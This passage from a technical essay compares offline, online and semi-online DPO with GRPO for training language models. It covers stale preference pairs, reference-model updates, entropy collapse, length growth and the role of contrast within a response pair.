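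Of these comparisons, this one separates the effects of data and loss most clearly. Switching from offline to online DPO changes the pairs but keeps the loss, and it adds 23 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5 on MATH-500. Switching from online DPO to GRPO changes the loss but keeps the source of the text, and the scores differ by less than 4 points in either direction. With an older GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO scored higher than GRPO on both chat benchmarks. Two other losses, one that used every combination of correct and incorrect solutions and one that added the GRPO loss to it, made no substantial difference in mathematics.

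The offline pairs went out of date as the policy changed. They were the model's own responses, so the gap didn't come from training on other models' text. On the chat task, training lasted 1,500 steps and each pass over the 1,000 prompts took 32. The offline run therefore reused the same pairs dozens of times, while the online runs used new responses on every pass.

Fresh data may not account for the whole gap, because Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model together with the generating copy in some runs. In mathematics, when the reference stayed fixed, online DPO's responses collapsed in length and its reward fell. Experiments with TR-DPO suggest that updating the reference can help offline DPO too, so an offline run with updates would have been a useful control. All the results also come from a single starting model.

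The semi-online results may be the most useful for developers. In mathematics, updating the generating copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. Between updates, a cluster can generate and score all the responses in parallel, without waiting for the trainer. But on the chat task, training with a 100-step interval was too unstable with the settings used.

Online training has its own problems. In mathematics, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities fell sharply in all the online and semi-online runs, and adding an entropy bonus to prevent this had mixed results. DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly, though less often when the small constant in Adam's denominator was larger. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. However, the chosen responses in the mathematics runs did not lose much probability, and adding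 a likelihood term for them did not help.

Training on fresh responses also improves only what the reward measures. Online DPO on chat alone lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together gave 57.3%, close to the result from mathematics alone, and a slightly higher AlpacaEval 2 score than training on chat alone.

### The contrast within a pair

Fixed pairs from other models can work well, as Geng and colleagues showed with responses from two small models. In their delta-learning view, the difference between the two responses matters more than the quality of either one. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, recommend adding better responses to the data. This widens coverage but isn't always necessary.

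The fourth policy in the three-response example shows how this can happen. The pair contains only a and b, but training on it makes c more likely because of the shared feature. If that feature is clear reasoning, c may be better than anything in the data. If it is the number of headings, the result is the model that wrote 81 headings. Song and colleagues make a similar argument with linear features: DPO can make an unseen best response more likely while making both responses in the data less likely, if the pairs cover the relevant features.

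Delta learning and the case for fresh pairs are compatible. Geng and colleagues compared their pairs with another fixed dataset, so their result doesn't show how much online training would have added.

The open recipe for the Olmo 3 reasoning model (2025) uses DPO on fixed delta-learning pairs, while the one for Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium (2026) uses DPO on pairs that the model writes during training.
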